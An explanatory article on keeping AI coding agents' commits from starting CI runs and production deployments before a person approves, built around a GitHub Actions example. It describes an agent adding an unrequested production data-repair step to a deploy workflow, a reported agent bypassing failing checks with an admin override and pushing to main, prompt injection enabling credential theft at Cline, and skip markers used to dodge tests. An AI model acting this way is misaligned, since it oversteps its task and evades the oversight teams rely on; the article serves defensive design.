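# Keeping AI agents' code changes from triggering deployments before a human approves

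## How a commit starts automation, and where a person can stop it

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits changes to a code repository with little supervision. The repository is a project's shared store of files and their history, and each recorded set of edits is a commit. On hosting services such as GitHub, many teams have automation that responds to commits by building the software, running its tests, putting up a temporary copy of the application or replacing the version that customers use (the version "in production"). The automation starts within seconds, and unless someone has set it to wait, it finishes with no person involved.

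Developers built commit-triggered automation for one another. A developer about to push a commit on a Friday afternoon generally knows what it will start and can wait until Monday. An agent may not know about the deployment setup, or may know and push anyway. Teams can therefore require a person's approval at several points between the commit and production, though each approval can prevent only the steps that haven't already run.

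### The example repository

Suppose a small web service for booking tennis courts keeps its code in one GitHub repository. The main line of development is the branch `main`. A branch is a separate line of commits that people can later merge into another. The repository holds three workflows. A workflow is a file that lists commands for an automation service (here GitHub Actions) to run when a given event, called the trigger, occurs.

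`test.yml` starts on every pull request, which is a proposal to merge one branch into another, with its own page for review and checks. It runs the tests against a test database. `preview.yml` starts on every push (an upload of commits) to any branch. It builds the application from the new commit and puts it at a temporary web address as a preview deployment. `deploy.yml` starts on every push to `main` and runs `terraform apply`. Terraform reads a written description of servers, databases and networks and changes a cloud account to match. This repository's description also names the application version to run, so the same command releases new code. While they run, all three workflows use secrets, which are stored credentials such as a cloud key.

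Bookings made late in the evening have been showing up under the wrong day, and a developer asks an agent to fix this. The agent corrects the time-zone handling in `dates.py`, which is what the developer wanted. But the production database already contains wrong dates, so the agent also writes a script to repair them and adds a line to `deploy.yml` that runs it:

```yaml
on:
  push:
    branches: [main]
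jobs:
  deploy:
    steps:
      # (setup steps omitted)
      - run: terraform apply -auto-approve
      - run: python scripts/repair_dates.py   # the agent's addition
```

Nobody asked for the last line, though it might look helpful. The script moves every late-evening booking by one day, which is correct only the first time it runs, and the next deployment would move the same bookings again.

The line above it runs `terraform apply` with the `-auto-approve` flag. When a person runs `terraform apply` by hand, Terraform prints the changes it is about to make and waits for them to type "yes". Nobody is at the keyboard in a workflow, so the team added the flag to skip that prompt. Most controls on an agent's change restore this approval step somewhere in the process.

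Few of the pull requests that agents write change application code and deployment files together. The share was about 4.5 percent in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026), which examined 26,999 merged pull requests, most of them by agents, from June and July 2025 in GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars. The study counted container definitions, Terraform files and some automation scripts as deployment files, along with workflows, so edits to a workflow like `deploy.yml` make up only part of the 4.5 percent. The larger of its two datasets also lacked file lists for nearly all of the pull requests by one popular agent, Claude Code. The figure is therefore a rough estimate for agents in mid-2025.

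### From push to production

If nothing holds the change, it sets off the following.

| Event | What starts | Secrets in use | What the run can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pushes to a new branch, `fix-dates` | `preview.yml` | Preview host's token | The preview host, and anyone who has the preview's address |
| The agent opens a pull request | `test.yml` | Test database password | The test database |
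| Someone, or the agent, merges into `main` | `preview.yml` again, and `deploy.yml` | Preview host's token, cloud key, production database password | The cloud account, the booking records and every user |

If the agent pushes a correction while the pull request is open, `preview.yml` and `test.yml` both run again.

The preview in the first row appears before anyone has looked at the change. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports that Guillermo Rauch of the web-hosting company Vercel said in June 2026 that coding agents triggered more than half of its roughly six million daily deployments, up from under 3 percent six months earlier. That total includes previews, so the figure doesn't show how many deployments changed anything in production.

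The run of `test.yml` is continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of each proposed change. To run the tests, the CI machine has to execute whatever the change contains, including new application code, new tests, and the install scripts of any package the agent added. This code runs on the same machine as the job's secrets (a job is a set of steps that a workflow runs on one machine). By default, GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks, the separate copies of a repository that outsiders work in. But when an agent works on a branch of the repository itself, its pull request can use the same secrets as a colleague's.

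The agent can also edit `test.yml`, and GitHub then runs the edited version. Any workflow can use a secret stored for the whole repository by naming it, so an edited test workflow could read the production cloud key, even though the original never used it. A team can prevent this by moving the key into an environment, a named deployment target (such as production) with its own secrets and approval rules. But an environment that accepts jobs from every branch gives the key very little protection.

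Triggers have a similar weakness because an agent's commit can change them. `deploy.yml` ignores the branch `fix-dates` only because one line limits its trigger to `main`, and when a commit is pushed, GitHub uses that commit's version of the workflow. If the agent had deleted that line, perhaps to test its repair script, the push alone would have started a production deployment before any pull request existed.

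Merging adds the agent's commits to `main`, which GitHub counts as a push to `main`. In the example, that push starts the deployment with no further step, so whoever merges the pull request deploys the code. An agent with write access can also push directly to `main` unless it is a protected branch, which accepts only changes that meet set rules, such as having an approval and passing tests. A direct push would not start `test.yml`, because only a pull request triggers it.

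How soon a merge reaches users varies by team. Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, deploys hourly. On a typical workday, its 12 to 14 deployments carry a total of about 70 pull requests, with one to three reverts, and each deployment goes to every user. This schedule leaves some minutes when a colleague might notice a bad merge. With the tennis service, a colleague has only the time the job takes to run.

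### Two dangers

Unreviewed code can run inside CI, where it may have access to secrets, and it can reach production. A control that prevents one of these may not prevent the other. For example, someone who steals a publishing credential from a CI job can release a package without getting a change merged. According to Veracode's *Mini Shai-Hulud*, a security company's analysis of attacks on software packages, malicious code running in a CI job with broad permissions may be able to read the repository's secrets, steal access tokens, tamper with release workflows and publish its own packages.

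Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, suffered a theft of this kind in February 2026. It was using an AI system inside GitHub Actions to sort the bug reports and requests that users file as issues. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown actor reportedly planted instructions for that system and, with the help of a second weakness in the workflows, obtained publishing credentials. On February 17 someone used one of those credentials to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed another program, OpenClaw, without users intending it. Cline revoked the credential the same day and described OpenClaw as non-malicious. It also audited its source repository and traced every commit on `main` during the period of exposure to an authorized team member or to an outside contributor whose change had been reviewed. The release never passed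 through a merge, so requiring approval for merges could not have stopped it.

Cline's case involved no commit by a coding agent. Well-documented cases in which an agent's own commit went through a pipeline and damaged production are harder to find, and two Amazon episodes are poor examples. The *Financial Times*, citing four Amazon employees, attributed a December 2025 incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS) to the company's coding agent Kiro pushing code to production. AWS denied this, telling The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. The cause and any role a pipeline played are in dispute. After reports about outages on Amazon's retail site in March 2026, Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI-assisted tooling. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew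 from an outdated internal wiki.

The worry about production rests less on known accidents than on how many changes get there without a recorded review. Soualhi and Suleiman studied agents' pull requests that mixed application code with deployment files. They found that between 43.1 and 56.2 percent, depending on the dataset, merged with no outside review, in a median of under 31 minutes. Developers probably read some of these first, since looking over an agent's work and merging it without filing a formal review leaves little trace in such data. Even so, a change to `deploy.yml` could plausibly go live in about half an hour.

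### What an approval is meant to catch

The agent may make a mistake that the tests miss. The new time-zone code could pass every test and still put bookings on the wrong day when the clocks change. To catch this, the approver needs to know something about dates or the service and read the code carefully.

Overreach is easier to see, because a request to fix a date bug gives no reason to touch `deploy.yml`, and the list of changed files would show that edit. But an overreaching agent may also skip the step at which someone would have seen the list. In *The Feature That Has Never Worked*, the developer Meiklejohn (2026) describes an agent that was told something was broken in production. It pushed straight to `main` without opening a pull request, used an administrator's option to get past failing CI checks, and merged before the tests had passed. When challenged, it could state which rule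 it had broken and why the rule existed. Meiklejohn logged so many of these episodes that they got their own label, `memory_without_behavioral_change`. This is one developer's record of one project, and it doesn't establish that the pushes deployed anything, but it is a reason to distrust any rule that exists only in an agent's instructions. Enforcing the same rule through branch protection, with no administrator's exemption for the agent, would have blocked the push regardless of how the agent interpreted the rule.

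The remaining cause is an outsider who plants instructions in the issues, comments or documentation that an agent reads as it works, a technique known as prompt injection. GitHub lists hidden messages in issues and comments among the risks of its own Copilot cloud agent, and filters out hidden text, such as HTML comments, before passing the input to the agent. A visible instruction halfway down a long bug report would presumably get through. The resulting change may look like an ordinary mistake or overreach. If its purpose is to steal a secret from CI, it can succeed while the tests are still running, before an approver who reviews only at the merge has seen it.

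Some products include a hold that is on by default. For example, Copilot cloud agent's changes don't start workflows until a person with write access approves the run. Teams have to set up other holds themselves, such as required reviewers, the people or teams who must approve a job before it can run against an environment. The tennis service could hold a change at the following points.

| Where the change waits | What the hold prevents | What it leaves unprotected |
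|---|---|---|
| At the push, with the agent confined to its own branch | A direct push to `main` | The secrets that `preview.yml` and `test.yml` use, since both run for the agent's branch |
| Before CI | Unread code running in `test.yml` | Production, if someone later merges without reading; previews that a hosting company builds outside the CI service |
| Before a preview | A live copy of unread code at a web address | The test job's secrets; production |
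| After a dry-run plan, a tool's list of the changes it would make, produced without making them | `terraform apply` making changes that nobody has read | Whatever Terraform does not manage, including the date-repair script |
| Before the merge | The push to `main` that starts `deploy.yml` | Every secret that jobs on the agent's branch can use |
| Before the deployment job | Use of the production environment's secrets | Secrets stored outside that environment; `main`, which already contains the change |

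## Limiting where an agent can push and what it can submit

A commit in an agent's working copy can't trigger workflows until it reaches the repository, so the push is the first point at which a team can hold a change. GitHub's products restrict pushes in two ways. Copilot cloud agent, which works on an assigned task in the background, can push to only one branch. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents such as Copilot, Claude or Codex inside GitHub Actions, gives the agent no write access and uses a separate job to submit what the agent has written.

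### Copilot cloud agent: one branch and a draft

Suppose the developer at the tennis service gives the late-booking bug to Copilot. GitHub lets only people with write access to the repository start the agent, and it never passes the agent comments from anyone else. This gives outsiders fewer ways to plant instructions. But the rule covers only comments, so the text of an outsider's bug report presumably still reaches the agent once a colleague assigns it.

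GitHub creates a branch for Copilot with a name beginning `copilot/`, and Copilot can push only to that branch. It can't run `git push` or other Git commands itself, because GitHub allows it only simple push operations. Copilot submits its work as a draft pull request, which nobody can merge until someone marks it ready. Copilot can't mark the pull request ready, approve it or merge it.

None of this depends on which files the agent changed. The draft could include both the fix to `dates.py` and the edit to `deploy.yml`, and a person would have to notice the second change.

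GitHub tells companies preparing to enable Copilot that a repository's branch rules also apply to the agent. Many teams require signed commits, which carry cryptographic proof of who made them, and Copilot at first couldn't sign its commits. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, the agent couldn't work in those repositories at all until GitHub added signing. Other rules about commit metadata may still block it.

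Copilot can now work outside the draft pull requests it opens. A developer can mention `@copilot` in a comment on an existing pull request to ask for changes. When GitHub (2025) introduced this, Copilot opened a second pull request on top of the person's, and the original didn't change until the person merged the agent's work into it. Copilot now has write access to the existing pull request's branch. If that pull request is no longer a draft, only the rules for merging keep the agent's commit out of `main`.

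Copilot can also work without a pull request. GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced a change that lets Copilot write to a branch, where the user reads the full diff (the list of changed lines). A pull request appears only when the user clicks a button or has asked for one in the prompt. This gives a person an early look before any workflow triggered by a pull request could start, but it doesn't hold back workflows triggered by a push.

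### GitHub Agentic Workflows: a patch and a second job

GitHub's *Under the hood*, an account of the system's security design, assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. The agent therefore runs in a container behind a firewall, with read-only access to GitHub. The token that authenticates its calls to an AI model stays outside the container, in a proxy that adds it to each request, so an agent following planted instructions has no credentials it could leak or use to push code.

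Its work reaches the repository as follows.

1. The agent edits files and commits them in its own copy of the repository. When it finishes, it records a request for a pull request in a structured output file.
2. The system exports every commit since the agent's starting point as a patch, a text file of the lines to add and remove, using the command `git format-patch`.
3. A detection job examines the request and the patch.
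4. If the detection job finds nothing, another job, which does have write permission, fetches the latest version of the target branch and applies the patch to a new branch with `git am --3way`.
5. That job pushes the new branch and opens the pull request.

The `--3way` option handles changes that colleagues have made to `main` in the meantime. If their edits don't conflict with the agent's, the pull request builds on the current `main`. If they do, the job applies the patch to the commit the agent started from, and the pull request page shows the conflict. GitHub doesn't run `pull_request` workflows until someone resolves it. Even without a conflict, tests don't start automatically, because GitHub treats pull requests opened by a workflow differently from those opened by a person.

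The agent's request is only data, and the job that reads it doesn't have to honor every field. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* lists these defaults:

| Setting | Default | What a different request or a larger patch leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Draft status | On | The job uses the team's setting, whatever the agent requested |
| Pull requests per run | 1 | The team can raise the limit in advance |
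| Files in a patch | 100 | Creation fails, with an error giving the count |
| Size of a patch | 1,024 KB | The team has to raise the limit for larger generated files |
| Target branch | Fixed before the run | The agent can choose another only from a list that the team has set |
| Protected files | No changes | The job refuses the patch |

The job also adds random characters to any branch name the agent proposes, so an agent that proposed `main` would get a new branch called `main-` followed by random letters and digits. A team can turn this off, and a further setting makes the job delete and recreate an existing branch of the same name. A team using both settings should first protect the branches it needs to keep.

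The size limits stop a runaway agent from submitting thousands of files. They don't help the reviewer much, because few people read 100 files closely and the harmful edit in the tennis example is one line long. The rule on protected files is much more relevant to that edit.

#### Protected files

By default, the job rejects any patch that touches `.github/`, which contains workflows, or any other top-level directory whose name starts with a dot. It also rejects changes to package manifests, such as `package.json` and `requirements.txt`, which list the outside packages a project installs. The same restriction covers instruction files for agents (`AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`) and `CODEOWNERS`, which specifies whose approval is needed to change certain files. It also covers `README.md` and similar documents, because agents often load them as background.

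The tennis patch edits `.github/workflows/deploy.yml`, so the job would refuse all of it, including the correct fix to `dates.py`. The run would then end with a failure report that names the workflow file and shows how to loosen the policy. Under the looser policy, `fallback-to-issue`, the system opens an issue that gives a person the change and instructions for applying or rejecting it. A third policy, `allowed`, removes the check.

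There are also ways to narrow a patch without refusing it. If the team lists `.github/**` under `excluded-files`, the system strips those files when it makes the patch, and the pull request would contain the date fix and a repair script that nothing runs. The team could instead name the only files the agent may touch:

```yaml
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    allowed-files:
      - dates.py
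      - tests/**
```

Under this setting the repair script alone would be enough to sink the patch.

A list of permitted files is stricter than the default protection, which checks a file's name and location but not what the file does. The default list doesn't include Terraform files, container definitions, or scripts in ordinary directories. If `deploy.yml` already ran `scripts/after_deploy.py`, the agent could add its date repair to that script and the patch would pass. Pull requests that change both application code and Terraform files, which Soualhi and Suleiman counted among their mixed changes, could also pass.

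The protection can also block ordinary work. An agent whose job is to upgrade packages has to edit a package manifest, so its team must exempt that file or set the policy to `allowed`. Even then, a push that changes anything in `.github/workflows/` needs a credential with the `workflows` permission, which the token that GitHub Actions gives each job can't have. To let the agent change those files, the team would have to set up a separate GitHub App (an account for software, with its own permissions) and grant it that permission.

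#### The check before the write job

GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes the job that runs between the agent and the write job. An AI model receives the workflow's source, the agent's output and the patch, and checks for signs of prompt injection, a leaked secret and a malicious patch. Finding any one of these stops the submission. A crash in the detection job also stops it, so an outage delays changes rather than letting them through unchecked.

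The checker is probably the weakest part of the design. By default it uses the same AI engine that did the work, so it may have the same blind spots, and text that misled the agent might mislead the checker too. GitHub gives no figures for how many bad patches the checker catches. It also isn't designed to catch honest mistakes, so it could reasonably pass the date-repair script, which leaks nothing and has no hostile purpose. Teams can add conventional scanners to the job or use them in place of the AI model.

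#### Optional permissions

How much control people keep also depends on which requests the team lets the agent make. The current list in GitHub's *Safe Outputs* includes merging a pull request, which is experimental and happens only after certain policy checks pass, and approving a workflow run that is waiting for approval. If the team enables both, an agent without write permission can ask a job to do the merging and approving that a person would otherwise do. The term "read-only agent" accurately describes the agent's process, but it doesn't cover what the whole system can do.

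A team can also let the agent push to existing pull requests, and can restrict it to those with a given label or title prefix. If the team sets neither restriction and permits any target, the agent can push commits to any open pull request in the repository. The workflow compiler warns about this.

### How other agents push

Other vendors' cloud agents differ on the same point, as Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Google's *Reviewing code changes* and Cursor's *Cloud Agents* show.

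| Agent | How a change reaches the repository | Does it wait for a click? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the web | The agent runs `git push`, which works only for the session's current branch | No |
| Codex cloud | The agent presents a diff, and the user can open a pull request from it | Yes |
| Jules | The user chooses "Publish branch" or "Publish PR" | Yes |
| Cursor cloud agents | The agent works on a separate branch and pushes it | No |

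Claude Code uses a proxy to limit where an agent can push. Git on the agent's virtual machine has a credential that only the proxy accepts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request, including the branch, before it attaches the user's real GitHub token and forwards the push. The agent therefore can't bypass the proxy with credentials it finds on its own machine.

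However, this limit applies only to pushes. Requests to GitHub's API also carry the user's real credentials, and Anthropic says operations on pull requests "work normally". If that includes merging, and the user is allowed to merge, only the repository's own rules would stop the agent from merging. Copilot is more restricted here, since GitHub never lets it merge, whatever the repository's settings.

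Codex and Jules are similar to the patch design, except that a person's click replaces the write job. The repository receives nothing while the agent works, so no push trigger can fire. OpenAI also removes secrets before the agent starts and leaves its internet access off by default. The user can read the diff before clicking, but the click doesn't prove that they did. A user who has come to trust the agent can publish a change to `deploy.yml` as quickly as any other change.

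Cursor asks for read-write access to each repository its agents edit, but the token an agent receives is narrower. Cursor said in the forum thread *Background Agents spawned via API cannot post PR comments or reviews* that the token allows pushes but lacks permissions for issues and pull requests. Users had reported this limit as a bug and Cursor called it a known issue, so an update could remove it. A branch rule is a more reliable way to keep the agent from merging.

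### What still starts on the agent's branch

Limiting which branches an agent can push to doesn't stop `preview.yml`, which starts on a push to any branch, including `copilot/fix-dates`. GitHub also runs workflow files that exist only on an unmerged branch, so the agent could add a new workflow file and start it with the same commit. GitHub's default hold on Copilot's workflow runs gives some protection, but it doesn't apply to an agent that pushes with an ordinary credential.

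Jobs triggered by an agent's code changes aren't bound by the agent's limits, because each job has its own token and may also have secrets. An agent confined to one branch could therefore write a workflow that pushes to another. For this reason, GitHub warns administrators who let Copilot's workflows run without approval that unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository.

The team can tell `preview.yml` to ignore Copilot's branches:

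```yaml
on:
  push:
    branches-ignore:
      - 'copilot/**'
```

Filtering preview deployments by branch name fails in two situations. When a developer asks Copilot to work on an existing pull request, the branch keeps the name the developer gave it, so the filter may not match. An agent can also turn the preview back on by deleting the filter in its own commit. A credential without the `workflows` permission prevents the deletion, because GitHub then rejects the whole push.

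#### Draft pull requests

Marking a pull request as a draft doesn't stop GitHub from running workflows on it. By default, a workflow with a `pull_request` trigger runs when someone opens a pull request, reopens it or pushes new commits to it. `test.yml` would run on Copilot's draft if GitHub weren't separately holding the run for approval.

To make a job wait, the team has to add a condition to it. A code snippet by myobie, in *Don't run GitHub Actions for pull requests that are drafts*, uses the following approach, shown here for `test.yml`:

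```yaml
on:
  pull_request:
    types: [opened, synchronize, reopened, ready_for_review]
jobs:
  test:
    if: ${{ !github.event.pull_request.draft }}
```

The `if` line skips the job while the pull request is a draft. `ready_for_review` is also needed because it isn't one of the default events. Without it, the tests wouldn't run when the pull request is marked ready, only after the next commit.

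For Copilot, this works as a hold because a person has to mark the draft ready. But an agent whose credentials let it mark its own draft ready can release the hold, and one that can push workflow changes can remove the condition. Even when the hold works, the agent gets no test results to help it correct its mistakes, and the first person to read the change is reading code that CI hasn't tested.

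#### Comments as triggers

Pull request comments can also trigger automation, without a push. Atlantis, a tool for running Terraform from pull requests, takes its commands from comments. Claude Code's optional auto-fix feature watches a pull request and pushes corrections in response to failed checks and review comments. It may also reply to reviewers from the user's GitHub account, with a label showing that Claude Code wrote the reply. Anthropic warns that a reply could trigger a tool like Atlantis, and suggests considering leaving auto-fix off in repositories where a comment can deploy infrastructure. The proxy's check on branch names doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to pushes.

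### Agents on a developer's machine

All the limits so far depend on a platform that keeps the real credential away from the agent. An agent that a developer starts in a terminal can usually use the developer's own credentials, such as an SSH key or a token saved by GitHub's command-line tool. If the developer can push to `main`, the agent can too, and GitHub attributes the push to the developer's account. The agent Meiklejohn describes pushed straight to `main` and used an administrator's override, so it must have had credentials that permitted both. Some cloud agents also act through a person's account. Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions*, for example, describes pushes made with the user's access token.

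Local agents come with other restraints, mainly permission prompts and sandboxes. Claude Code asks for approval before it runs most commands. Anthropic acknowledges that constant prompts can lead people to approve without paying attention, and reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84 percent in its internal use. The sandbox restricts which directories the agent can change and which servers it can reach, but a list of permitted servers can't allow a push to `fix-dates` while blocking one to `main`, since both go to GitHub.

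By default, Codex on a developer's machine has no network access and can write only inside the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A `git push` therefore can't reach a remote repository until the developer changes a setting or approves an exception.

Developers can also build a proxy similar to the cloud vendors' locally. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* shows how to set up a proxy that inspects each request leaving the sandbox. The proxy's starting policy lets the agent read from GitHub but blocks writes. When Claude Code tries to create a file in a repository, the proxy denies the request and logs the reason. The developer can then decide which writes to permit.

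If the agent must have a token, the developer can at least limit what the token allows. *Authenticate with forges*, a guide to running Claude in a sandbox, assumes that a compromised session can read the token. It recommends one that covers a single repository, expires after 7 to 30 days and has no permission to change workflows unless the task needs it. Without the workflow permission, the agent couldn't have pushed its edit to `deploy.yml`. It could still have pushed the rest of its changes to `main`, because GitHub's tokens grant write access to a whole repository, not to a single branch. Only a rule on `main` itself would have blocked that push, and the rule must also apply to the developer's account.

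### Instructions and skip markers

The easiest control is to instruct the agent not to change deployment files. GitHub's guidance for large organizations includes a sample instruction file with the line "Do not modify CI/CD workflow files without explicit approval." (CD, continuous deployment, is the automatic release of tested changes.) An agent that follows this line would not have changed `deploy.yml`.

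A team shouldn't depend on instruction files to restrict an agent. According to the same GitHub guidance, agents and code editors differ in which of these files they read, so a rule in `CLAUDE.md` may never reach an agent that looks only for `AGENTS.md`. GitHub also advises teams to read some session transcripts to find agents that ignore their instructions, but a transcript shows this only afterwards, when the workflow may already have run. A protected-file rule or a token without the `workflows` permission restricts the agent whether or not it has read the instructions.

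Instructions are still useful alongside those limits. Agentic Workflows rejects a whole patch if it changes even one protected file, so an agent that knows to avoid `.github/` is less likely to waste a run. Instructions can also include requests that no setting covers, such as not writing scripts that alter production data.

Some teams have agents put `[skip ci]` in their commit messages. According to GitHub's *Skipping workflow runs*, this text stops workflows that would otherwise start on a push or a pull request. `[ci skip]` and `[no ci]` have the same effect, as does a closing line reading `skip-checks: true`. But the agent writes the commit message, so this restriction works only if the agent includes the marker. If it includes `[skip ci]` in four commits and omits it from a fifth, the fifth push starts `preview.yml` on a version that contains all five.

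The marker also covers only those two kinds of trigger. It has no effect on GitHub's `pull_request_target`, a variant that takes its workflow from the default branch (here `main`) and can expose secrets if that workflow runs the pull request's code. The marker can also block a deployment the team wants. If someone merges the change and the marker ends up in the message of the resulting commit on `main`, GitHub would skip `deploy.yml` too, and the team might believe it had released a fix when it hadn't.

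An agent could also use the marker to avoid tests it expects to fail. If the repository requires those tests, GitHub leaves the skipped checks "Pending" and blocks the merge. To clear them, someone has to push a commit without the marker, which starts the tests on the agent's code.

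## Requiring approval before CI runs on an agent's pull request

Automated tests are programs, and an agent may have written the ones that run on its pull request. Suppose the agent adds a test for late-evening bookings to the tennis service. Tests often begin by emptying the database tables they use, so that old records can't affect the result. If the agent also edited `test.yml` to connect to the production database, perhaps because the test database held no late bookings, the test would delete every customer's bookings when CI ran it, even though nobody had merged or deployed the change.

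The job also has a token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, for calling GitHub's API, and depending on the settings it may allow writing to the repository. In a March 2026 security roadmap, GitHub acknowledged that repository-wide secrets are hard to use safely and that the CI machines it supplies can send data to any address on the internet. A script that finds a secret can therefore send it to an attacker. The roadmap cites recent attacks on tj-actions/changed-files, Nx and trivy-action as a sign that attackers now target CI itself as well as the software it builds.

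A team can reduce these risks by having a person read the change before any of it runs.

### GitHub's hold on Copilot's runs

GitHub turns this hold on by default for Copilot cloud agent.

1. Copilot pushes its changes to a pull request, and GitHub holds the workflows that would normally start.
2. A person with write access reads the diff. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes in `.github/workflows/`.
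3. If the person is comfortable running the code, they click "Approve and run workflows" in the box at the bottom of the pull request where merging also happens.
4. GitHub starts the workflows, with whatever token and secrets they normally have.

The agent's code doesn't run in CI unless someone approves the workflow run. GitHub deletes runs that have waited for approval for more than 30 days, according to GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks*.

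On the tennis service's pull request, the approver would see changes to `dates.py` and `deploy.yml` and a new script, `repair_dates.py`. The edit to `deploy.yml` goes beyond the agent's task. Approving the tests at this point would do no harm, because the deploy workflow's trigger is still limited to `main`, so the edit wouldn't run yet. But having seen the edit, the approver can ask Copilot to remove it before the merge.

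The diff doesn't show everything that will run. If the agent adds a package, the approver sees one new line in `requirements.txt`, while the CI machine installs all of the package's code. The approver also has to know which secrets each workflow uses, since an unchanged workflow doesn't appear in the diff.

On GitHub, anyone with write access can approve a CI run on Copilot's pull request, so the developer who gave Copilot the task can approve the run without involving a colleague.

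#### A new click for each push

An approval doesn't carry over to later commits. When GitHub introduced the approval button for human contributors in April 2021, it explained that an approval applies to "the current commit only" and that an update needs a new one. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* says that the company treats Copilot like an outside contributor when it opens a pull request or pushes changes. An approval for the date fix therefore doesn't let Copilot run CI on a later commit that edits `test.yml`.

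Forgejo, an open-source system for hosting repositories, lets the approver choose whether approval covers future commits. Clicking "Approve once" releases only the waiting runs. Clicking "Approve always" marks the pull request's author as trusted in that repository until someone revokes the trust. If the author is a coding agent, the approver would be trusting code that the agent hasn't written yet.

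GitHub says it holds workflows when Copilot pushes changes to a pull request, and the approval button is on the pull request's page. It's less clear whether a workflow such as `preview.yml` is also held when Copilot pushes to a branch that has no pull request yet. A team with secrets in such a workflow should test this case with a harmless change first.

### From cryptocurrency miners to Copilot

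GitHub created the approval button to deal with people mining cryptocurrency. As coin prices rose in early 2021, miners opened pull requests from forks to run their software on the target repository's CI, and GitHub might block the repository owners' accounts over the abuse. GitHub responded by penalizing the account that hosted the fork instead and by requiring approval before CI ran on first-time contributors' pull requests. Maintainers couldn't opt out at first, but in July 2021, after feedback, GitHub gave them settings to control when approval was required.

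In the 2021 mailing-list thread *GitHub actions restrictions*, a SciPy developer called it tiring for large, active projects to click on every pull request to approve CI. The developer mentioned a proposal to require approval only when a change touches sensitive files, such as shell scripts or those in `.github`, but wasn't sure this would be enough to block malicious code. The same doubt applies to agents' pull requests, because a test that reads a job's secrets can be an ordinary Python file in `tests/`, which a filter for sensitive files would let through.

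The miners' forks had no access to secrets, so the approval mainly protected computing time and the owners' accounts. With Copilot's branches, the same approval also protects the repository's secrets, which are more valuable.

According to GitHub's guidance for companies, Copilot's sessions can't read secrets stored for Actions. But a workflow that runs Copilot's code can read them, and the approval step lets a person decide whether to allow that.

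#### The setting that skips approval

In March 2026, GitHub added a repository setting that removes the approval step for Copilot. If a repository administrator turns off "Require approval for workflow runs" in the Copilot cloud agent settings, workflows start as soon as Copilot pushes. GitHub acknowledged that requiring approval delays test results for Copilot's work, and said that some teams may want to iterate faster despite the risks.

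GitHub warns on the settings page that unreviewed code may gain write access and reach Actions secrets. The warning applies to mistakes as well as attacks. For example, if approval isn't required, a test that accidentally empties production tables would start within seconds of the push.

Approval is still the default, but any repository administrator can turn it off. GitHub advises enterprise owners to tell those administrators in advance which setting the enterprise prefers. A company with hundreds of repositories would then depend on each administrator to follow that preference.

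### Pull requests that a workflow opens

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the job that submits an agent's patch uses its own `GITHUB_TOKEN` by default, and GitHub lists the pull request's author as `github-actions[bot]`. Until June 2026, CI didn't run on these pull requests.

The cause was a rule that prevents loops. A workflow that runs on every push could correct the code's formatting by pushing its own commit. If that commit started the workflow again, the cycle might never end. GitHub therefore ignores most events that a workflow causes with its own token. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* lists two longstanding exceptions, `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch`, which exist to start workflows deliberately.

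The rule kept unread code out of CI, but if a repository didn't require passing tests, a person could merge a bot's pull request without noticing that no test had run. GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* acknowledges that the old rule allowed such accidents.

Requiring the tests created a different problem, because checks that never started could not pass. In *Workflow not running for pull requests made by bots*, vadi2 described the workaround at Mudlet, an open-source program for playing text-based games. Someone force-merged each pull request by hand, which meant turning the branch's push protection off and back on each time.

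#### The second token

Teams could also start CI with a second token. GitHub's *Triggering CI*, which describes the older rule, gives this method for Agentic Workflows:

1. A developer creates a personal access token that can write to the repository's contents, and stores it as a secret.
2. The agent's workflow opens its pull request as usual, and no tests start.
3. The system uses the second token to push an extra, empty commit to the same branch.
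4. GitHub treats this as an ordinary push and starts both the `push` and the `pull_request` workflows.

The last commit is empty, but CI tests the whole branch, including everything the agent wrote. In the tennis repository, `preview.yml` would start as well as `test.yml`.

A team can instead use the second token for all operations on the pull request. The token's owner then becomes the pull request's author, and GitHub notes that this approach grants more permissions than the empty commit needs.

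#### The June 2026 change

When a workflow uses its own token to open or reopen a pull request, or to push a new commit to it, GitHub now lets the `pull_request` workflows run once someone with write access approves them. Other changes the workflow makes to the pull request, such as adding a label, still don't start any workflows, and neither does a plain push. The edition of *Triggering a workflow* for GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines, still gives the older rule.

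Before the June change, a team needed the second token to get any tests to run. Now the token's main effect is to skip the approval, because GitHub runs the workflows without a prompt when the push comes from a personal token or a GitHub App. A team that added the token in early 2026 just to make its tests run may now be skipping an approval prompt it has never seen.

This can be hard to notice because Agentic Workflows automatically recognizes a secret called `GH_AW_CI_TRIGGER_TOKEN`, even if the workflow file doesn't mention it. Someone checking whether agents' code waits for approval should therefore look at the repository's list of secrets as well as its workflows.

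### How the hold depends on who pushed

GitHub holds a run or lets it start based on which account triggered it, not who wrote the code. The same edit to the tennis service could therefore be held or run depending on the credential used to push it.

| Who pushes the change | `test.yml`, triggered by the pull request | `preview.yml`, triggered by the push |
|---|---|---|
| A developer, or an agent with the developer's credentials | Starts immediately | Starts immediately |
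| Copilot, on a pull request, with the default setting | Waits for a click | Waits for a click |
| Copilot, with approval turned off | Starts immediately | Starts immediately |
| A workflow using its own token | Waits for a click | Doesn't start |
| A workflow using a personal token or a GitHub App's token | Starts immediately | Starts immediately |

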